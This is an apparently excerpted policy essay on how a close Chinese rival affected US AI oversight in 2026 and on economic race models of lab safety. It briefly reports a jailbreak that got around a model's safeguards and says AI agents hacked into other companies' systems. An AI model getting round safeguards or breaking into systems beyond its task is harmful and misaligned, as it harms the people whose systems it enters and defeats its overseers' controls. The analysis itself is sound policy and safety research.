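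This is the strongest evidence from these two years against the idea that a close follower makes a leader careless. But it is weaker than it first looks, because the government took its only compulsory step before Kimi K3 came out, when its own testing office had recently put the American lead at about eight months.

### The steps in order

Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. This was a sharp turn for an administration that had revoked Biden's AI order on its first day. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the Center for American Progress, Conner also argued that Biden's rules for AI companies were small in comparison.

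| Date in 2026 | Step | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs an order on early government access to models | No |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department cuts off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners | No, but at the government's request |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | |
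| **July 16** | **Moonshot AI releases K3** | |
| Early August | Officials finish the framework for early access | No |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | No |
| December 3 | The same companies accept deadlines for auditors and controls | No |

### Hacking ability and the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Defenders can use such a model to repair software flaws and attackers can use it to exploit them, so it helps whoever gets it first. In early May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

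Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials. One clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory license.

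*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

The number of days matters more when a follower is close. Thirty days is about an eighth of an eight-month lead, but more than two thirds of a six-week lead. The 90 days in the draft would have been twice as long as a six-week lead. These shares overstate how much of its lead a lab would lose, because it can run its own tests in the same period.

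Trump's order mentions "adversaries" who steal American technology but does not name China. It lists "global AI dominance" among its aims. Its tests cover hacking but not other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check all its users, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

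Anthropic wrote that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the department's letter did not explain the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique revealed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every lab would stop almost all new releases. But it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a law sets out a fair and transparent procedure.

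Anthropic was defending its own product, but others also doubted the government's reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and said it apparently followed a report from Amazon rather than a formal test. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so the article left open whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

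The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that officials had a real concern and did not only want to punish Anthropic. The government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, even though the company was on much better terms with the administration and its cofounder Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. The motive matters because, if officials only wanted to punish Anthropic, the episode is not evidence of how a leader treats safety.

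### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology had raised concerns about GPT-5.6. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile foreign governments could use the model.

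OpenAI complied but objected, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders of computer systems. The company had already spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards and had rated the model below its "Critical" threshold for hacking.

GPT-5.6 was cleared within twelve days. Fable 5 was offline for nineteen days and came back after Anthropic added safeguards against the jailbreak. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. These delays were short, but a year earlier OpenAI's testers had complained of having only days to examine o3.

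Officials treated foreign access as part of the danger in both cases. A rival can therefore be a reason for oversight, because the government wants American hospitals and power companies to fix their software before hostile hackers have an equally strong tool. These repairs become more urgent as followers get closer, because defenders have less time. However, this concern supports checks on who gets a model first, and gives a lab little reason to look for dangers unrelated to hacking.

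### A license in all but name?

Critics on both left and right, including the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress, concluded that the government now decided when labs could release models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called the system an involuntary licensing regime. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. But two people told CNBC that it had begun to choose which companies got early access to models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (a report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

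The critics have the better case, because a lab that has just seen a competitor's model disappear overnight will probably treat a government request as an order. But the system is hard to judge as a safety measure. Conner reported in October that officials still had not published the framework or made clear which models it covers.

Some people argued against these restrictions by pointing to competition from China. On June 30, the analysis firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limiting the release and export of American models could slow innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". The argument became more persuasive two weeks later, when Moonshot AI released K3.

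### Oversight after K3

K3 reopened the debate about how tightly to control American models. Chow listed this as one of three difficult questions for Washington, along with whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models and how to spread American technology abroad. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on."

The administration went ahead with its plans, and officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, about three weeks after K3 came out. But the framework leaves out open models, and the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

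American labs can fairly complain that the government may ask them to hold back a closed model while anyone can download a Chinese one. In the summer of 2026, this complaint was weaker for hacking than for everyday coding, because K3 was still far behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws. If followers catch up in hacking too, a 30-day head start will help defenders less, unless the government finds a way to deal with open models.

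### Rogue agents, voters and the September accord

The next step had much more to do with problems at home than with China. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 17 to 20, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Republicans also faced local anger about data centers before the midterm elections on November 3, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

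On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies promised to have independent auditors check whether their models work as intended and to keep the models from breaking into computer systems. They also accepted oversight by independent members of their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

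*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Sacks was satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

On October 4 Trump announced a task force to carry out the policy, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and one of its reported aims was to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

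The task force and the six companies met on December 3 and agreed on dates. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

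Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. In September OpenAI had two versions of Astra ready within about three weeks of each other. Without a deadline, an auditor could easily finish reviewing a model after the company has replaced it.

### How officials used China to limit oversight

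Trump mentioned competition mainly when he explained why he wanted to limit oversight of AI. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

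In 2026, the follower was an argument for keeping oversight light, while the government's reasons for acting at all were hacking ability, runaway agents and voters. The administration seems to have preferred voluntary measures all along, with an exception for Fable 5. Every step after K3 was voluntary, but this is weak evidence that the smaller gap made officials more cautious about binding rules, because Trump had already ruled out licenses in the order of June 2, six weeks before K3.

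### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments were already discussing AI safety before the dispute over K3. A commentary published in late July, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, described their progress as "delicate and necessary".

The talks continued after the White House's July charges against Moonshot. In September, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily. Trump and Xi Jinping also met at the White House that month and agreed to create a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

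Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had threatened to sanction Chinese companies for distillation, also promoted the talks. On November 10 he described plans for a new dialogue, which Trump and Xi were to advance at their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen. The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

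A week later, neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The plan resembles the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding, and it is easy to agree on because neither country has to give anything up. In the plans Bessent described, neither country promised to test its models for longer or delay a release.

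The small gap may have helped the talks, since a country years behind would have few dangerous models to warn others about. But the talks began before K3 and were tied to trade negotiations that both governments wanted to protect for other reasons. The administration had already put off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing.

### Would near-equals agree to slow down?

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would favor a pause in AI development if every other company and country paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer a slower pace if all rivals accepted it, but he thought an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. Neither man risked having to slow down by saying this, because nobody expected all rivals to stop. But the statements suggest that both men kept up their pace because of the competition rather than because they were sure it was safe.

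Near-equals have more reason to make such an agreement. A leader that is two years ahead can pause alone for six months and still be ahead, but a leader with a six-week lead that wants more time for testing has to persuade the follower to wait too. The follower also gives up less when the gap is small, because a joint pause keeps the gap as it is, and a country two years behind would be agreeing to stay two years behind.

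Nuclear history gives this argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. But Eisenhower's advisers had favored the 1958 halt to nuclear tests because it would preserve an American lead. Rivals therefore don't have to be equal to reach an agreement, though equality may make a lasting one easier for the weaker side to accept.

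The main objection is that neither side could check whether the other was keeping its promise. Suppose both countries stop training stronger models, but the follower cheats and the leader takes three months to notice. If the follower started eight months behind, it would still be five months behind when it was caught, but if it started six weeks behind, it would be about six weeks ahead. So a small gap makes an agreement more attractive, but it also increases the advantage from cheating.

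Checking is also harder for AI than it was for missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites. A satellite can find a data center, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Even after Moonshot published K3's weights, outsiders could not determine how the company had trained the model.

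Inspectors inside the labs could see much more. But a pause would need inspectors whom both governments trust, and in December 2026 American companies were only beginning to hire auditors for themselves. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could be a first step, because inspectors need to agree on what a dangerous result looks like. However, the two countries could compare methods for years without opening any data centers to each other.

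Amodei proposed a different solution at Davos. He argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out. This would avoid the problem of checking on China by leaving it too far behind to matter, so it depends on a large gap. Like his case for export controls, it also assumes that Chinese chipmakers will stay far behind. Amodei and Hassabis would still have to persuade OpenAI, Meta and xAI to agree.

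## What race models and experiments predict when a rival gets closer

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of technology races, and in many of them the gap between the rivals affects how careful the leader is. In the best-known model of an AI race, a close follower makes the leader less careful. In some newer models, a close follower makes the leader more careful, but only if both rivals fear the same disaster and the leader expects the follower to slow down too.

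### How a small gap can force a leader to cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first, and only the winner's safety level matters.

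A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI is safe with probability s. The follower could instead win by taking fewer precautions. To finish first, it must set its own safety just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. So it undercuts the leader if

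s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ / e.

To stay in front, the leader keeps its safety down to Δ / e, or chooses full safety if Δ / e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out the payoffs behind it. With e = 0.5, it gives these results:

| Gap | Leader's safety | Follower's payoff, whether it undercuts or not | Risk of disaster |
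|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |

If the leader chose full safety with a gap of 0.3, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.7. Winning would then be worth almost 0.7 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.6. The follower never overtakes the leader, but the threat that it could makes the leader's AI dangerous.

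### How long safety takes and how much winning is worth

In this model, the gap is the leader's lead divided by the lead it would lose by taking every safety precaution. At a gap of 1, a leader that takes every precaution ends up level with a follower that takes none.

Suppose full safety delays a model by a year, and e is 0.5. The two-year lead that American companies thought they had before R1 would allow full safety. On Epoch AI's index, R1 was two and a half months behind o1, which is a gap of only 0.21. With that lead, the leader's safety would fall to 0.42, which means a 58% risk of disaster. But if full safety delays a model by only two months, either lead would allow it.

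So a close follower threatens slow safety work much more than it threatens quick tests. This reasoning fits Amodei's claim that a lead of one or two years would leave time for interpretability research, which takes years.

Enmity (e) matters as much as the gap. The idea that a close follower calms a race depends on e falling, because a lab loses less by coming second if it can match the winner within months. But the leader becomes more careful only if e falls by a larger proportion than the gap does. If the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, e has to fall from 0.5 to below 0.17 for the leader to become more careful.

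Bova and colleagues studied windfall clauses as a way to lower e. Under such a clause, companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner gives away half, and each company values a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar of profit. This has the same effect as lowering e from 0.5 to 0.31. The risk of disaster falls from 40% to 4% at a gap of 0.3, but only from 80% to 68% at a gap of 0.1.

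All these numbers depend on strong assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race has a finish line and one winner, that teams choose their level of safety once, and that each extra bit of safety slows a team by the same amount. They also assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone and that the follower is willing to risk one to win.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, pointed out that AI development may have no finish line and that companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Even then, they expected a leader with a larger lead to have less reason to trade safety for speed. They also noted that latecomers to a market can have an advantage, because they can use the leader's research and know more about what customers want. If being first is worth little, companies have less reason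 to neglect safety to get there first.

### Knowing the gap and having several rivals

A follower can exploit the leader's caution only if it knows how far behind it is, so Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. For two teams with e = 0.5, each with a random capability between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 42% if each knows both capabilities, 56% if each knows only its own, and 0% if neither knows any. The risk disappears in the last case because a small cut in safety would raise a team's chance of winning too little to justify the danger.

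By this logic, DeepSeek made the race more dangerous just by publishing R1 and its test scores, which showed everyone how small the gap was. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other afterward. When rivals can respond, openness can make a race safer.

Adding teams also increases the danger. With three teams that know everything, the average risk rises from 42% to 53%. But the leader's safety depends only on its gap to the second-best team. If OpenAI leads and Google is second, a Chinese lab in fourth place can get much closer without affecting OpenAI's safety, as long as it stays behind Google.

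This changes if some rivals mind losing more than others, which Armstrong and colleagues mention but do not work out. Suppose Google is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese lab is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.75. Google would undercut OpenAI only if OpenAI's safety exceeded 0.8, but the Chinese lab would do so above 0.4, so the more distant rival sets the limit on OpenAI's safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), simulates rivalry between labs from the first AI that can do machine-learning engineering by itself to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the simulation, three competing labs take 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves the labs' joint interest, they take 69 months, with a 4% risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a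 forecasting group, so the contrast between the two outcomes is more informative than the individual figures.

Gan also found that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published every advance immediately, because none could then get ahead. R1's release only partly met this condition. DeepSeek published its method, but the American leaders kept theirs secret, so they could still gain by hurrying.

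### What patent races add

Economists began to model such races decades ago, usually with a patent as the prize and no risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh trace their work in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) to studies by Fudenberg and three coauthors (1983) and by Harris and Vickers (1987), in which companies watch each other's progress and respond. In these models, a company that falls far behind may give up because it will probably lose, and the leader can then relax. Harris and Vickers found that both companies try harder as the gap narrows, so effort peaks when they are level.

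Aghion and colleagues (2005) found that innovation rises as competition increases, then falls. Companies that are level with each other innovate to get ahead. A company that is behind has less reason to catch up if fierce competition will take away the profits.

These results suggest that R1 should have made American labs work harder, which is different from making them careless. A company in a patent race risks wasting its money, while a careless AI lab can also harm its rivals and everyone else.

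### When rivals fear the same disaster

Amodei's and Hassabis's remarks at Davos about a joint slowdown prompted Fudenberg and Koh to ask when two companies would stop on their own. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that develop AI at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The company that is further along can cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Each wants to continue as long as doing so raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster over the same period.

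Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces this percentage gain and may increase it. This is reasonable in a contest for customers, because a company without a serious rival already has most of them, while a company level with its rival can win many by moving slightly ahead. With one set of their numbers, a company whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 units of development, but two level companies could continue to 3.5. A close rival therefore makes the race more dangerous in their model, but this result depends on an effect that they assumed rather than derived.

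Whether the companies stop depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. If they learn immediately, neither goes beyond the limit of 3.5, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out too slowly, the first to stop loses customers while its rival keeps increasing the danger, so both may race until disaster strikes.

Armstrong and colleagues found that learning how strong rivals are made a race more dangerous in a model where teams choose their level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh found that information can make a race safer in a model where companies learn that a rival has stopped and can then stop too.

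Trust matters too, because each company may suspect that the other will never stop. Both race to disaster when trust is low, almost always stop when it is high, and may do either when it is in between. At intermediate levels of trust, learning sooner what the other company has done can even do harm, because each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

A second model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), lets companies slow down and speed up again. A company can advance at any speed up to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. A company's progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

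They compare two patterns of behavior. In racing, both companies always go at full speed. In pacing, companies that are level with each other and with safety research advance only as fast as that research does. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are:

| Danger of racing | General condition | What the companies do |
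|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two limits | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − g)α | Pace |

Racing adds 1 − g to a company's speed. Below the lower limit, the extra profit growth when both companies race outweighs the danger, so neither has a reason to hold back. The upper limit is the profit growth a company gives up when it slows down and its rival does not. Above the upper limit, a company does better by slowing down even if its rival never does.

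In the middle range, a smaller gap can make the leader more careful. A leader that slows to the speed of safety research lets the follower catch up and loses the extra profits from its lead. If the lead is small, the leader has less to lose and soon reaches the point where both companies move at that slower speed.

The model's formulas show this when the danger is constant at 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. A leader that starts level with safety research and races forever earns 0.345 for each unit of its current profit. If it slows down and expects the follower to do the same after catching up, it earns 0.370 with a gap of 0.1, but only 0.337 with a gap of 0.5. It therefore slows down only if the gap is below about 0.29. This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found.

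The leader slows down only because it expects the follower to slow down too later. If the follower would keep racing after catching up, a leader with a gap of 0.1 earns just 0.340 by slowing down, so it races as well.

Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models. With the same numbers, pacing works only if a company cannot hide a new model for longer than about 0.6 units of time, because otherwise it could build too large a lead before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by tracking what labs develop internally. They wrote about companies but thought their results might also apply to the United States and China.

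### When the leader slows down and the follower does not

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studied a leading country that restrains itself while a follower six months behind continues at full speed. Gan used the same 18-month simulation and gave the follower a safety program half as productive as the leader's. The table shows the risk of catastrophe from either country:

| What the leader does | Risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Part of that risk from the follower, in points | Risk if the follower's danger continues |
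|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 | 99% |
| Limits its risk in each month | 97% | 47 | 99% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 36 | 97% |
| Races, but spends more on safety | 57% | 16 | 99% |
| Slows down throughout and spends more on safety | 41% | 31 | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 10 | 94% |

Without a follower, the monthly limit would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and using older models would lower it to 68%. With a racing follower, both policies make the world more dangerous. They slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable, and let the follower catch up with weaker safety, so the world has two very dangerous programs for longer.

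This result holds only if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI for defense. If the danger from the follower continues, neither policy is worse than racing. Even if the danger does end, the other three kinds of restraint reduce the risk, and the early pause reduces it most. Gan's figures therefore count against slowing down late and support an early pause for safety research.

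The leader can also pause for longer than the length of its lead before the follower catches up. In the simulation, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from what it learns from the leader. The follower has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap after the leader stops. A follower that made all its progress through its own research would take only six months, and one that also had as much computing power as the leader would take 4.4 months.

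This makes the dispute about distillation more important. If Moonshot AI depended heavily on American models, the United States could pause for longer than the gap alone suggests. A pause would use up the lead much faster if Moonshot could have built K3 without American models.

In the simulation, both main American policies against Chinese labs would delay the follower somewhat. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time. Cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter, as chip controls might do, adds 1.5 months.

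A joint pause avoids the problem of a racing follower, but each country could cheat. As both install more chips during the pause, a secret program could catch up faster. In Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Enough monitoring to sustain the pause would be worth its cost to both countries only until about month 19. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and learned nothing from it, the agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper. Gan chose the values and costs in this example, so month 19 is not a forecast for a real treaty.

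### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. A player also earned points in each round:

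| Player's choice | If the opponent chose Safe | If the opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest received 100 points, or the two players split the points if they tied. But players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

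People often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk of losing their points was 90%. At that maximum, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, each would have 68 points but only a 10% chance of keeping them, for an average of 6.8.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. People did not choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. People who had taken bigger gambles in an earlier task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

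The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. In a regression without interactions between the predictors, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice (coefficient 0.86). For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the chance would rise to about 70%.

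Even this pattern is less certain than it looks. The coefficient fell to 0.64 in the main regression with interactions. In a similar analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, it was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs where both people tended to take risks.

The effect of being ahead or behind is weaker still. It depended on what the two players had done in the previous round. The table adds up the coefficients of the most detailed regression. A negative number means that players were less likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were:

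| Previous round | Effect of each step ahead on the log-odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.30 |
| Only the opponent chose Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | +0.17 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.21 |

After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player one step behind had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe as a player one step ahead. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). The direction reversed after players had chosen Unsafe themselves, and the interaction behind this reversal was statistically stronger (coefficient 0.47, p = 0.011). In regressions without interactions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

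If the finding holds, the laggard took more risk and the leader did not. Earlier experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review also found that people take greater risks when they are unlikely to win. Meta's alarm when DeepSeek overtook it in open models fits this pattern better than anything OpenAI did after R1.

The copying result is more relevant to a leader, because OpenAI's clause about careless rivals permits a similar response. But the experiment could not show whether having a close rival changes behavior, because every player had one and the researchers varied only the risk. Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered them, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

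### Which assumptions fit the United States and China

The two-player models fit Washington better than they fit OpenAI. For the American government, China was the only serious rival, so only the gap with China matters. OpenAI also had Google and Anthropic close behind it. By Armstrong and colleagues' logic, DeepSeek could affect OpenAI's safety only by coming closer than those two companies, or by having much more to lose from OpenAI's success. This is consistent with OpenAI's anonymous testers mainly blaming American competitors.

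The assumption of full information only partly fits. Everyone could examine R1, but outsiders did not know what OpenAI or DeepSeek had in development. Fudenberg and Koh's version with secret models is closer to the real situation, and in that version secrecy makes restraint harder.

Nobody knows whether the race has a finish line. American officials who spoke of "dominance" acted as if it did, which corresponds to an e close to 1. Altman expected most models to become interchangeable, which implies a lower e. For the same gap, the formula Δ / e therefore predicts more pressure to cut safety under the officials' view than under Altman's.

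The belief in a shared disaster fits 2026 better than 2025. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, leaders who see little danger race whatever the gap, and Vance seemed to see little danger in his Paris speech. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 without a promise from Moonshot AI to do the same. In the model, a leader does this only when the danger is above the upper limit. However, OpenAI was also protecting its reputation and its position with the government, motives the model leaves out.

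At lower levels of danger, the leader slows down only if it expects the follower to do the same, and the United States and China had given each other little reason to expect that.

Gan assumes a six-month gap, which is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. He also gives the follower a weaker safety program, which fits what testers found in R1 and K3. The American delays of 2026 were much shorter than the 12-month pause in the simulation.
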